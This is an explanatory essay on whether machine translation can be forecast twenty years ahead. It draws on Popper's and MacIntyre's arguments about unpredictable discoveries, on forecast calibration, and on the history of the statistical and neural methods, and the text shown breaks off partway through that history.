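# Forecasting machine translation twenty years ahead: unforeseeable breakthroughs and the record of AI predictions

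## What a twenty-year forecast about machine translation has to get right

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech from one human language into another by a computer, without human help. It differs from computer-assisted translation, in which a human translator corrects a computer's draft or searches a database of earlier translations for a matching phrase. A forecast about one may not hold for the other.

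Researchers began to propose the idea in the late 1940s, soon after the first computers, and gave the first public demonstration in 1954. The field has since gone through four generations of methods, which Gain, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2025), in *Bridging the Linguistic Divide*, put in this order:

- Hand-written rules, from the 1950s to the end of the 1980s. Linguists and programmers wrote dictionaries and grammar rules for a pair of languages, and the computer applied them.
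- Statistical translation, from about 1990 to the mid-2010s. Programs worked out from large collections of translated text, such as the French and English records of the Canadian parliament, which words and phrases most probably correspond.
- Neural translation, from the mid-2010s. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a very large number of internal values, picks up translation from examples of whole sentences.
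- Large language models, in the 2020s. These are neural networks that learn to predict text on a very large scale, and they can translate although nobody built them only for that.

The dates are rough, because research groups kept using older methods alongside newer ones. *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001) dates the end of rule-based dominance to 1989, and *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, dates Google Translate's move to a neural system to 2016. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), the report on the field's main yearly contest, is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". The University of Amsterdam entered all 23 translation directions of this year's contest, WMT26, using large language models both to write candidate translations and to vote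 on the best one (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*).

Here, a breakthrough means a new method that changes what systems can do and that nobody could have reached by refining the methods then in use. The move from rules to statistics qualifies, because adding grammar rules to a program does not make it learn from translated text. The engineers behind Systran, a commercial rule-based system, only refined it when they made it more modular and added languages over the years. Some cases are less clear. Within the neural generation, researchers added attention, which lets a network concentrate on the relevant words of the source sentence, and then built the Transformer, the network design that large language models also use. Someone who counts these as breakthroughs will find more of them in the record than someone who counts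 only changes of generation.

### Four things a forecast may be about

People who argue about the future of machine translation are often arguing about different things, such as the quality of the output, the number of languages, the price, or whether anybody will use it.

Translation quality can only be judged for a given kind of text and purpose. *Machine translation and human translation* (Hutchins, 2001) divides the demand for translation into three kinds: some people want text fit to publish, some want the gist of a document they will read only once, and some want to exchange messages with someone whose language they do not speak. An error rate that is acceptable in chat messages can be dangerous in weather warnings.

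A forecast of how many languages machine translation will cover has to specify what counts as coverage. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of systems from Meta that covers more than 1,600 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, whereas earlier work had reached about 200 with good quality. By the team's own evaluation, the models "understand sufficiently well" just over 400 languages. They give what the team calls non-trivial results when translating out of all 1,600 and into about 1,200. Translating into little-documented languages has proved harder than translating out of them. A prediction of "1,600 languages by 2026" would therefore be right, partly right or wrong, depending on which of these counts it meant.

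Cost includes computing and the wages of whoever corrects the output. It can fall without any gain in quality. Alastruey and colleagues report that their models of 1 to 8 billion parameters (the internal values a network adjusts as it learns) match or beat a general-purpose model of 70 billion at translation, and a smaller model needs less hardware.

Actual use follows only loosely from the other three. In 1966, for example, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), set up at the request of the research's US government sponsors, found machine translation slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee was right for decades if "useful" means fit to publish without correction, since Hutchins could still write in 2001 that the output of every commercial system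 needed revision before publication. But some organisations found the output worth having, and by that standard the committee was wrong almost at once. The US Air Force, which already had a crude system for Russian, replaced it with Systran in 1970. In 1976 a program called Météo began translating weather forecasts in Canada, and the European Commission bought an English–French version of Systran.

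None of those systems depended on a breakthrough. They all used hand-written rules, as did the systems the committee had examined. A forecaster in 1966 could have done better without foreseeing statistical or neural methods, just by noticing that some readers would accept rough translations and that some texts, such as weather reports, have a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns. The argument that unforeseeable breakthroughs make the future unforeseeable therefore applies most to quality in demanding texts. It applies less to cost and use, where people can make a lot of progress with existing methods.

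### What a usable forecast contains

A usable forecast needs an event, a date, a probability, and resolution criteria, meaning a rule fixed beforehand for deciding whether the event took place. Old forecasts about technology usually lack at least one of these. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead and found that he could learn little from them. Some were precise enough to judge, such as one from 1977 that the average American car would do 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Others were like this one from 1964: "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." Nobody can judge that without knowing how accurate a weather forecast has to be to count as reliable.

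A forecast is hard to judge without a stated probability. Suppose that half of a person's predictions come true. That is a good result if the person gave each one a 50% chance, but a poor one if the person was 90% sure. Muehlhauser found that most long-range forecasters either gave no degree of confidence or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which readers interpret very differently.

"Machines will translate perfectly one day" fails on every count. "One day" sets no deadline, so the sentence can never turn out false. "Perfectly" is worse, because, as Hutchins points out, a text always has several possible translations that suit different circumstances, and no translator, human or otherwise, has ever produced the perfect one. A forecast that someone can check has to replace perfection with a comparison. It might read:

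> There is a 60% probability that by 31 December 2046 professional translators will have rated a computer's unedited translations of short stories at least as highly, on average, as versions by experienced literary translators. The ratings must come from a blind test published by the organisers of the WMT contest. The test must use at least 20 complete stories translated from English into German, Japanese and Swahili, and the result must hold in each language. If the contest no longer exists, a peer-reviewed test of the same design will count. If nobody has run such a test by then, the forecast is void.

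The 60% is only a placeholder. The last two sentences are fall-back rules, which may decide how the forecast is judged, because over twenty years contests close and statistical offices stop publishing their tables. Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts future events, recommends such rules in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. The guidelines also recommend a check that they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant look into the future and say definitely whether the event had happened? A question about whether machines will "translate perfectly" fails this check, because the clairvoyant would have to ask what the questioner meant.

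The rewritten question is narrower than the original. Someone who meant poetry, or simultaneous interpreting at a trial, won't accept 20 short stories as a substitute, and a computer could pass this test without being able to translate most of the world's languages. The Metaculus guidelines recommend asking several narrow questions instead of one broad one. For translation, that would mean also asking how many languages pass a set test, how much it costs to translate a million words, and what share of adults used machine translation in the past month. The answers may well support different conclusions about progress, as they did after 1966.

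### Horizons, medians and calibration

A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. A forecast made in October 2026 about October 2046 has a horizon of twenty years, twice the ten-year minimum that Muehlhauser sets for a long-range forecast.

When a group of people forecast the same thing, researchers usually report the median, the date or value with half the forecasts below it and half above. Suppose eight people forecast the year in which a computer will pass the short-story test, and their answers are 2028, 2030, 2033, 2038, 2042, 2050, 2075 and 2100. The median is 2040, midway between the fourth and fifth answers. If the last person changes 2100 to 2500, or to "never", the median stays the same, but the ordinary average would rise by fifty years in the first case and be undefined in the second. For this reason, researchers prefer medians in surveys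 about far-off dates.

The quartile range covers the middle half of the answers, which here runs from 2033 to 2050 once the two earliest and two latest are set aside. It measures how much the forecasters disagree, but people often misread it as the span in which the truth will probably fall. Eight experts who trained in the same department and read the same journals may agree to within three years and all be wrong.

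Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance and seven happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only four happen, the forecaster was probably overconfident. A single event is weak evidence of calibration, since things with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

Ten forecasts are too few to show whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. If events given a 70% chance really do happen 70% of the time, exactly seven out of ten will happen in only about 27% of such sets. If they really happen 60% of the time, seven or more will still happen in about 38% of sets. Distinguishing these two cases with reasonable confidence takes well over a hundred forecasts. That is inconvenient for questions that resolve next month, but with a twenty-year horizon, a forecaster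 would have to make a hundred or more separate predictions and then wait two decades before anyone could judge the probabilities.

Forecasters can also be well calibrated just by sticking to easy questions. Muehlhauser's example is someone who gives 50% to every toss of a fair coin. This person will be very well calibrated but no help to anyone. A forecasting record should therefore be compared with that of a crude method, such as extending the existing trend in a straight line.

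### The claim that nobody can know

One objection is that nobody can forecast what machine translation, or artificial intelligence more broadly, will be able to do in twenty years, because that depends on breakthroughs, which cannot be foreseen.

The objection applies to enthusiasts, many of whom, as Hutchins recounts, wrongly predicted in the 1950s that fully automatic systems would arrive within a few years. It applies equally to confident denial, because if nobody can know which breakthroughs will come, nobody can know that none will. Someone who says a computer will never translate a novel as well as a good literary translator claims as much knowledge of the future as someone who promises it by 2035. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first researcher the Massachusetts Institute of Technology appointed to work on machine translation, argued in 1960 that systems with output indistinguishable from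 a human translator's were "impossible in principle". Four decades later, Hutchins judged that this pessimism had not been completely justified.

The objection that breakthroughs are unforeseeable is easy to accept if a forecast is a flat statement that something will or will not happen. It is a much bolder claim if forecasts include probabilities. An insurer cannot foresee which houses will burn next year, but it can still set sound premiums because it has records of many thousands of houses. The main methods in machine translation have changed only three times, and the hard question is whether so small a record can support a useful probability. Declining to forecast does not avoid that question, because a student deciding this year whether to train as a translator is acting on some view of 2046, whether or not she puts a number on it.

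Six kinds of evidence bear on the answer: the philosophical argument that nobody can predict future discoveries; the history of the breakthroughs and how much warning preceded them; tests comparing computers with professional translators; past forecasts, about translation and other technology, that researchers have checked against events; forecasting tournaments and surveys of AI researchers; and calculations based on measured trends and on how often comparable things have happened.

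## The argument that future discoveries cannot be predicted

The best-known version of the objection comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper was arguing against "historicism", his word for the belief that history follows laws from which people can foretell its later stages, as Karl Marx foretold that socialism would replace capitalism. Although Popper was not writing about technology, his argument concerns every kind of future discovery, so it covers methods of translation too.

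### Popper's five steps

Popper had the main ideas of the book by 1935, and at first he thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. By 1957 he believed he could refute it "for strictly logical reasons". In outline:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
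3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible, and historicism collapses.

Steps 1 and 2 are the premises. Few people dispute that knowledge shapes history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the discovery of antibiotics as an example, and uses Thomas Malthus to show how the premises work together. Malthus, an English economist writing around 1800, expected population to outgrow the food supply and bring mass starvation. He reasoned from the farming knowledge of his day and could not know what people would later learn about producing food.

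One failed forecast doesn't prove that all such forecasts must fail, but the journalist Dan Gardner argues in *Future Babble* that many more have failed in the decades since Popper first made his case. The philosopher Sidney Hook, however, complained in *On Historical Understanding* that people who had watched large predictions fail were giving up on historical generalisation altogether, when they could have used the failures to correct their hypotheses.

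Popper's claim that nobody can predict future knowledge therefore needs support other than the list of failures. He argues that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, illustrates this with the internet. If anyone in 1957 had clearly conceived of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery.

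Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. He eventually published a longer argument that he considered a proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), and the preface gives its result, that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. As a simplified example, suppose a computer starts a calculation at noon that will end at midnight, and at five past twelve somebody asks it for the answer. If it finds a shortcut, it has finished the calculation early, not predicted the result. Without a shortcut, it gets the answer at midnight, too late for a prediction. Popper extended the result to whole societies, arguing that scientists who share their findings form, in effect, one large predictor, so a society cannot calculate its own future knowledge either.

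The computer in this example can still report at five past twelve that it will finish around midnight, as an ordinary progress bar does, and its users can already plan what to do with the answer. The timing of a discovery is much harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the remaining steps. But Popper's proof rules out only having the result itself ahead of time.

The proof also does not apply to a predictor that already knows more than the people whose knowledge it predicts. A company that has tested a better translation system but not yet released it can forecast next year's public systems quite well. Outsiders, who cannot, may mistake the new system for an unforeseeable breakthrough.

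### MacIntyre's wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born moral philosopher who had lectured on the sources of unpredictability in human affairs in 1972, illustrates the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credits to Popper. Two people are talking about the future in the Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because predicting it in full has required him to invent it himself.

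MacIntyre's version is narrower than Popper's. Popper's proof covers any new result, even the answer to an unfinished sum, while MacIntyre is concerned with radically new concepts that people do not yet have words for. His argument applies to a description of whatever replaces large language models, but not to a forecast that these models will become cheaper or make fewer mistakes after training on more text, since the forecaster can describe those improvements with existing concepts. A breakthrough, in the sense of a method that nobody could have reached by refining the old ones, is close to what MacIntyre had in mind.

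MacIntyre's argument applies only to predictions that describe a discovery in full. His Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that people would one day move heavy loads with much less effort. In *Are Generic Predictions Enough?*, the philosopher of economics Alexander Rosenberg separates generic predictions from specific or quantitative ones. He thinks that economists have so far managed only generic predictions, and he is not satisfied with that. But he calls them an important kind of prediction and almost certainly a necessary step towards specific ones.

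MacIntyre gives three other reasons why human affairs are hard to predict. People cannot predict their own decisions before making them. They try to outguess one another, so each person's plan depends on everyone else's. And small accidents, such as a leader catching a cold, can have large consequences. These reasons have little to do with discovery, but they matter for the use of machine translation. Whether courts will let a computer interpret at a trial in 2046 depends partly on judges and legislators who have not yet considered the question, however good the computer is.

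Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected MacIntyre's position, replying that if it were right there could never be any social science. *Comments on MacIntyre* (2013), a response to one of his later papers, describes the difficulty as epistemological, in that it may come from people's incomplete understanding of the causes at work rather than from any gap in the causes themselves. If so, people who understand more should predict somewhat better. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre himself also lists things that make life predictable, including statistical regularities. For example, people know that they will catch more colds in winter whether or not they know why.

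### What the critics dispute

The British philosopher of science Peter Urbach questioned Popper's arguments against historicism in a 1978 paper, *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?*, and returned to the subject in 1985 with *Good and Bad Arguments against Historicism*. Much of the dispute, in these papers and elsewhere, is about whether logic alone can establish Popper's conclusion.

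One objection is that Popper's claim about future knowledge is true only by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an article from an institute that promotes the Austrian school of economics, gives the example of a professor who tells his students that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the right answer to a question whose right answer they don't know. His reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, if "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has it now. This does not show how much of it there will be, or whether a forecaster can correctly guess some of what people will later accept.

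A defender of Popper can answer that the past is full of discoveries nobody anticipated, and that the future will surely be similar. The Mises Wire article accepts this as a conjecture from experience, and one worth betting on, whereas Popper claimed a proof. But anyone who argues from experience has accepted that the past is evidence about future discoveries. It is then hard to reject other evidence of the same kind, such as how often researchers have solved similar problems and how long they took.

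Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, gives the most substantial defence of Popper's argument. The paper reconstructs the argument and answers some of its critics, but also argues that it rests on a weak form of historicism itself. One possible reason is that Popper's conclusion that history is unpredictable depends on a long-range prediction, that knowledge will keep growing and changing events. If it stopped, history might become easier to foresee. Likewise, anyone who claims that AI in twenty years is unknowable because of breakthroughs is predicting that breakthroughs will come, or at least may well come, and that they will be large enough to matter.

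Popper wrote in the preface that he had refuted the prediction of developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge might influence them. Economists could still predict that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. His political advice depended on such predictions, since he wanted governments to reform one thing at a time and check what happened. Vaden Masrani uses this point in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, a dispute with Brett Hall, who denies that anyone can form expectations about human behaviour in this way. Masrani answers with Popper's own phrase about "comparing the results obtained with the results expected", which requires a prediction.

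Some forecasts depend more on new knowledge than others. Macdonald (1995), in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism*, cites Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger, who defended prediction in the social sciences in 1975 by asking what type of future knowledge is involved. A forecast of the number of forty-year-olds in 2046 depends little on new science, because they had all been born by the end of 2006. New science may or may not matter a lot to a forecast of how well computers will translate in 2046, depending on how much existing methods can still improve.

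Popper used "rational or scientific methods" to mean something like deriving a result from laws and known conditions, as astronomers do for an eclipse. Olaf Helmer, a founder of futures studies, rejected that standard. *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement* describes his view that a prediction need not follow strictly from laws and that the tacit knowledge of experts is essential to it. Popper's argument is far stronger against someone who claims to derive the future than against someone who gives a probability of 60% and accepts a score afterwards. Popper and the forecaster can both be right, because they want different things from a prediction. *Revisiting Popper* (2009), an essay on social theory, agrees with Popper that no general theory can describe and predict the whole state of a society. A forecast about blind ratings of twenty short stories does not require such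 a theory.

### Four questions about a discovery

The statement that nobody can predict a discovery runs together four questions:

- What will the discovery be?
- When will it come?
- Will any come at all?
- What will it make possible?

Prime numbers show that some things about a future discovery can be predicted even when its content cannot. Nobody can state today the largest prime that mathematicians will know in 2046, because anyone who stated it and proved it prime would already have made the discovery. But Euclid proved that there is always a larger prime, and volunteers with computers have been finding record-breaking ones for decades, so somebody will very likely find a new one by then. The date can be roughly estimated from the past rate. A record prime has few consequences, so they are easy to foresee.

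Popper and MacIntyre's argument is strongest against predictions of what a discovery will be. Even apparent exceptions support it. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be, and Johann Galle then found Neptune there. In predicting the discovery in detail, they had already made most of it. Partial predictions remain possible. The Mises Wire article mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who foresaw what television would do without understanding how to build a set.

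The argument is weak when applied to whether a discovery will come at all. A doctor can think it likely that researchers will cure a disease within thirty years without any idea what the cure will be. She might base this on how often researchers have cured diseases of that type, how well they understand its cause, and how many teams are working on it. None of this amounts to a law, and she may be wrong. But Popper's reasoning doesn't make her estimate incoherent, because she doesn't claim to know the cure already.

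Another remark of Popper's is more troublesome for her. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, he argues that observing one unique process cannot help anyone foresee its future. The most careful study of a single caterpillar, for example, would not reveal that it will turn into a butterfly. The history of machine translation is also a single process. A forecaster could reply that people do predict butterflies, because they have seen other caterpillars, and that other technologies can be used in the same way. How much this helps depends on how closely those technologies resemble machine translation, and translation software and, say, the jet engine are much less alike than two caterpillars of the same species.

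The wheel example doesn't rule out giving a date for an invention that the forecaster can't describe, but the forecaster has little to base the date on. A bridge builder can add up the time each stage will take, while someone waiting for an unknown method has no stages to add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that long-range unconditional forecasts work only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", like the solar system. Machine translation is none of these, because its progress depends on computer chips, investors and research in other fields, and its methods have changed in kind.

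Many people fall back on trends, but Popper warned against treating them as laws. A trend lasts only while the conditions behind it last. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, adds that a longer forecast leaves more chance for the conditions to change or some other event to interfere, and that nobody can be sure of having listed all the conditions. This justifies widening the range of dates as the horizon grows, but not refusing to give a range, since conditions sometimes last for decades and a forecaster can study how long they usually last.

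Giving up on dates entirely also makes a forecast impossible to prove false. Nikolai Bukharin, the Bolshevik theorist, claimed in *Historical Materialism* (1921) to predict the direction of social change but not its timing. The promise that machines will translate perfectly "one day" has the same problem. Popper made a similar complaint about later Marxists, who explained away each failed prediction. To make a checkable forecast, a forecaster has to combine "whether" and "when" by asking whether something will happen before a stated date.

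Some discoveries are defined by their effects, so a forecaster can predict the main effect without knowing how the discovery will work. "A cure" means whatever makes the patients well, and a forecaster can similarly ask about "a method whose unedited translations pass this test" without specifying the method. Wider effects are much less certain, partly because a forecast can change what people do. McDonough points out that Marx, by publishing his account of the flaws in capitalism, gave capitalists the chance to correct them and so helped to defeat his own forecast. A widely believed forecast that computers will replace translators could also put students off the profession, and the resulting shortage might push clients towards computers sooner than quality alone would have.

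### What a forecast for 2046 needs

The short-story forecast is that by the end of 2046 professional translators will rate a computer's versions at least as highly as those of experienced literary translators. Forecasters can estimate the chance that some method, old or new, will be good enough in time without knowing what the next method will be. Refining existing methods may be enough. If it is not, someone may still invent a new method and develop it far enough to pass the test by then. MacIntyre's argument applies only to this second possibility. It implies that forecasters cannot know the new method's design, which makes the probability harder to estimate but not unknowable.

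Some people need to know what the discovery will be. A research director choosing which of five approaches to fund, or a chip maker deciding what sort of processor to design, gets little help from hearing that some approach will probably work. Popper's argument is much more discouraging for them than for a student who wants to know whether translation will still be a paid profession.

Forecasters can also predict a minimum level of ability without knowing about future breakthroughs. As the Mises Wire article observes, people in the future will presumably keep most of what people know now. If computers translate a text well in 2026, they will almost certainly be able to translate it well in 2046. This forecast assumes that things go on more or less normally. Macdonald reports an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which a meteor destroys all human society without refuting the theory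 that societies tend to develop their productive forces. The forecast also covers only what computers will be able to do. A company may withdraw a service or raise its price, and a system that nobody retrains will slowly get worse at translating new texts as people coin new words.

### Why a permanent limit is harder to forecast than a success

A forecast of success means that at least one method will do the job, while a forecast of a permanent limit means that no method ever will, so a single working method would make the first true and the second false. Popper built his philosophy of science on this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no number of observations can verify a universal law, but one genuine counter-instance contradicts it. A scientific law is in that sense a prohibition. The law of conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the statement that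 there is no perpetual motion machine.

Someone who forecasts success can use evidence about an existing method to argue that refining it will be enough. To forecast a permanent limit, one has to rule out every method, including those that nobody has thought of and that, by MacIntyre's reasoning, nobody can even list. The forecaster therefore needs a reason that applies to a method without knowing what it is. Showing that hand-written rules failed and that large language models make mistakes no amount of training will remove would rule out only those two methods.

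It is sometimes possible to prove that no future discovery will achieve a goal. In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement in formal logic is provable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such procedure can exist. Their result covers even programs that nobody has yet written, because it rests on precise definitions of the task and of what any program can do. It is also a reason for optimists to be cautious, since people may discover in future that a goal is out of reach.

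Nobody has a proof like that for translation, which has no precise definition and allows many acceptable versions of a text. The limits that hold for every method are modest. For example, the English sentence "My cousin rang" does not show whether the cousin is a man or a woman, but a French translator has to choose between *cousin* and *cousine*. If nothing else in the text settles it, no method can recover the answer. A human translator will ask the author or guess, and a computer can do either, so missing information limits people and computers alike. Bar-Hillel claimed a stronger limit in 1960, one that stops every machine but no competent human, when he argued that machine output equal to a human translator's was impossible in principle.

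The unpredictability of breakthroughs weakens the claim that computers will never pass the short-story test more than the claim that they eventually will, because an unforeseen method can only add to the ways of succeeding. This advantage shrinks when the optimist claims to be sure of a date. Someone who is certain that computers will pass the test by 2030 has to rule out every obstacle not yet encountered, such as a collapse in funding or a weakness in present methods that shows up only in long texts. Those obstacles are as hard to list in full as the unknown methods that the pessimist has to rule out.

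When forecasts are stated as probabilities, the two sides are often saying the same thing, because a 60% chance of success by 2046 is a 40% chance of failure by then. They differ in how their probabilities change for later dates. The chance that some method has succeeded by a given year can rise or stay level as the year gets later, but it cannot fall. Someone can reasonably give 70% to "not by 2046" because new methods take a long time to appear and mature. Giving the same 70% to "never" means expecting that if no method succeeds by 2046, none ever will, and slow progress is no reason to expect that.

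## How much warning past breakthroughs in translation gave

Popper and MacIntyre showed at most that nobody can fully describe a discovery before making it. People may still have known roughly what was coming. The history of machine translation is a good place to check, because the researchers left dated letters, papers and reviews.

Three dates matter for each new method: when the idea was first published, when it first gave a strong result, and when it came into general use. A result counts as strong if the method nearly matched or beat the established systems of its day in a test. General use begins with adoption by Google Translate, the best-known public service.

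### Weaver's memorandum of 1949

Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the natural sciences programme at the Rockefeller Foundation, did more than anyone else to start research on translation by computer. Hutchins recounts that Weaver did not know that inventors in France and Russia had patented mechanical dictionaries in 1933.

Weaver first tried the idea on Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In their letters (Weaver and Wiener, 1947), Weaver wrote that when he looked at a Russian article he told himself it was really in English, "but it has been coded in some strange symbols". He would be satisfied with clumsy translations of scientific papers. Wiener replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague, and that mechanising language beyond reading aids for the blind seemed "very premature". Weaver answered that a vocabulary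 of 2,000 words, plus every possible pair of them, comes to only about four million entries, which he thought a modern computer could handle.

Two years later he sent a memorandum to some 30 acquaintances, according to Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*. In it, Weaver (1949), in *Translation*, made four proposals:

- Use the context. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, and nobody can tell which from the word alone. Someone who also sees enough words on either side can. Weaver asked how many words that would take.
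- Use logic. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved in 1943 that a machine with loops of a certain kind can draw any valid conclusion from a finite set of premises. Weaver inferred that translation is solvable in principle, as far as written language is logical.
- Use code-breaking. A wartime acquaintance had told him of a colleague who deciphered a Turkish message without knowing Turkish, or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver guessed that he had relied on the frequencies of letters and letter combinations.
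- Use what all languages share. Weaver compared speakers to people shouting from separate towers who could talk easily if they went down to a common basement. A computer might translate Chinese into a universal form, and from there into Arabic.

Weaver called this last approach the most promising, but he wanted statistical studies of meaning to come first. He thought perfect translation was "almost surely unattainable", but that a process with a known percentage of errors could almost surely be achieved. Scientific American's *Translating Machines?* brought the idea to the public in December 1949. Research began at four American institutions in the next few years, according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

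Some of that research used statistics. Researchers at the RAND Corporation analysed a large collection of Russian physics texts to extract glossaries and grammatical information. They then had editors correct the computer's rough translations, revised the glossaries and rules, and repeated the process. But the computers and text collections of the 1950s were too small for a method based on statistics alone, and most groups wrote rules.

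### Statistical translation, 1988

The group at IBM that returned to Weaver's decoding idea had spent the previous fifteen years on speech recognition. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the speech group, which he ran, treated the sound of a sentence as a garbled version of the words the speaker intended. For translation the group kept the mathematics and changed the letters. It treated a French sentence as a garbled version of an English one, and looked for the most probable original:

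Ê = arg max P(F | E) × P(E)

F is the French sentence, E is any English sentence that might have produced it, and Ê is the one the computer chooses. The translation model gives P(F | E), the probability that a translator would turn E into F. The language model gives P(E), the probability that someone would write E. "Arg max" means picking the E that makes the product of the two largest.

The French sentence *J'ai faim* translates word for word as "I have hunger". Suppose, with invented figures, that the translation model gives "I have hunger" a probability of 0.3 and "I am hungry" only 0.1. The language model, trained on a great deal of English, gives "I am hungry" a probability fifty times as high. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives a ratio of 0.3 to 5, so the computer chooses "I am hungry" without anyone having written a rule for the phrase.

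The translation model learns from many pairs of matching sentences. If *la maison* appears opposite "the house" and *la fleur* opposite "the flower", then *la* probably goes with "the", because they occur together both times. That leaves *maison* for "house". The program starts with every pairing equally likely and repeatedly revises the probabilities. The language model counts how often one word follows the two before it. Many good sequences never occur in a given collection of text, so the IBM researchers combined the counts for three-word sequences with those for word pairs and single words to avoid giving a new sequence a probability of zero.

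Systems that drew on translated text could be improved by adding more text, without writing more rules. *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation* reports that Makoto Nagao, who led machine translation research in Kyoto, said rule-based systems were hard to improve because nobody was confident which rule to change to handle a particular expression.

In the 1970s the speech group struggled to find text, because it wanted ordinary English sentences with a vocabulary of only a thousand words. *Twenty Years of Bitext* (Brown and Mercer, 2013) describes how the group rejected IBM manuals, Voice of America broadcasts and children's books, which all used too many words, before settling on patents for lasers. Later the group got about 100 million words of legal depositions, which IBM had digitised only because the US government was suing it. The crucial collection, the Canadian parliamentary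 debates, came from a conversation that a colleague, John Cocke, had with a stranger on a plane. Brown, Mercer and others first used the French half in 1987 or 1988, while Jelinek was on his summer holiday.

IBM sent the results to COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer wrote on 1 March 1988 that Weaver had recognised the statistical approach in 1949, and that it "was universally recognized as mistaken by 1950". The reviewer added, "The crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek calls this a rejection, but the proceedings of the Budapest meeting included a paper by Brown, Cocke and colleagues, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (1988).

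In June, Peter Brown presented the work in Pittsburgh to specialists in machine translation. Pierre Isabelle, who was there, told Way that people shook their heads and grunted in disbelief, and that few understood the technical part. Walter Daelemans remembered some of the audience laughing it off as a return to word-for-word translation, which he thought was probably fair at the time. Isabelle remembered Brown announcing that statistics would eradicate rule-based research, but Brown denied this and said his colleagues agreed with him. Unlike the COLING review, these are memories from long afterwards. But Harold Somers, who sat on the same panel, wrote only two years later in *Current Research in Machine Translation* (Somers, 1990) that the reaction was "hostile, to say the least". He admitted that he had joined in, although the early results were not significantly worse than those of conventional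 systems.

Attitudes to statistical methods changed quickly, but the methods took much longer to come into wide use. The same conference series took "Empiricist versus Rationalist Methods" as its theme in 1992, and Whitecomb (1992) reported in *Statistical Methods Gaining Ground* that the trend might lead to major breakthroughs. Wilks (1993) conceded in *Developments in MT Research in the US* that IBM had done better than many sceptics believed it could, but added that its system had not equalled Systran. Google did not replace Systran with its own statistical system across its translation service until 2007.

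### Neural translation, 1997 to 2016

The original kind of neural translation system has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence one word at a time, updating a long list of numbers so that the final list represents the whole sentence. The decoder starts from that list and writes the translation one word at a time. Training adjusts both networks together until they give high probabilities to translations that people wrote.

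Statistical systems counted words and short phrases as separate items, so a sentence about cats did little to help them translate one about dogs. A neural network represents words used in similar ways with similar lists of numbers, so what it learns about one carries over to the other. It can also use everything it has written so far, whereas older language models used only the last few words.

Two groups in Spain published designs for translating with neural networks in 1997. Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco described an encoder and decoder in *Recursive Hetero-associative Memories for Translation*, and Asunción Castaño and Francisco Casacuberta trained networks on very restricted sentences. Robert Allen had tried something similar in 1987 with a few dozen words of English and Spanish. Philipp Koehn, a leading researcher in statistical translation, wrote in 2017 that the 1997 designs were strikingly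 similar to current ones. But training them on enough text to handle more than toy examples needed far more computing than anyone had at the time, and researchers dropped the idea for almost two decades.

Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom, at Oxford, revived the idea of translating with neural networks in 2013. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, at Google, trained a neural network on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. It scored 34.8 on BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely the wording matches a human translation, against 33.3 for a standard statistical system. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published this type of network in 1997.

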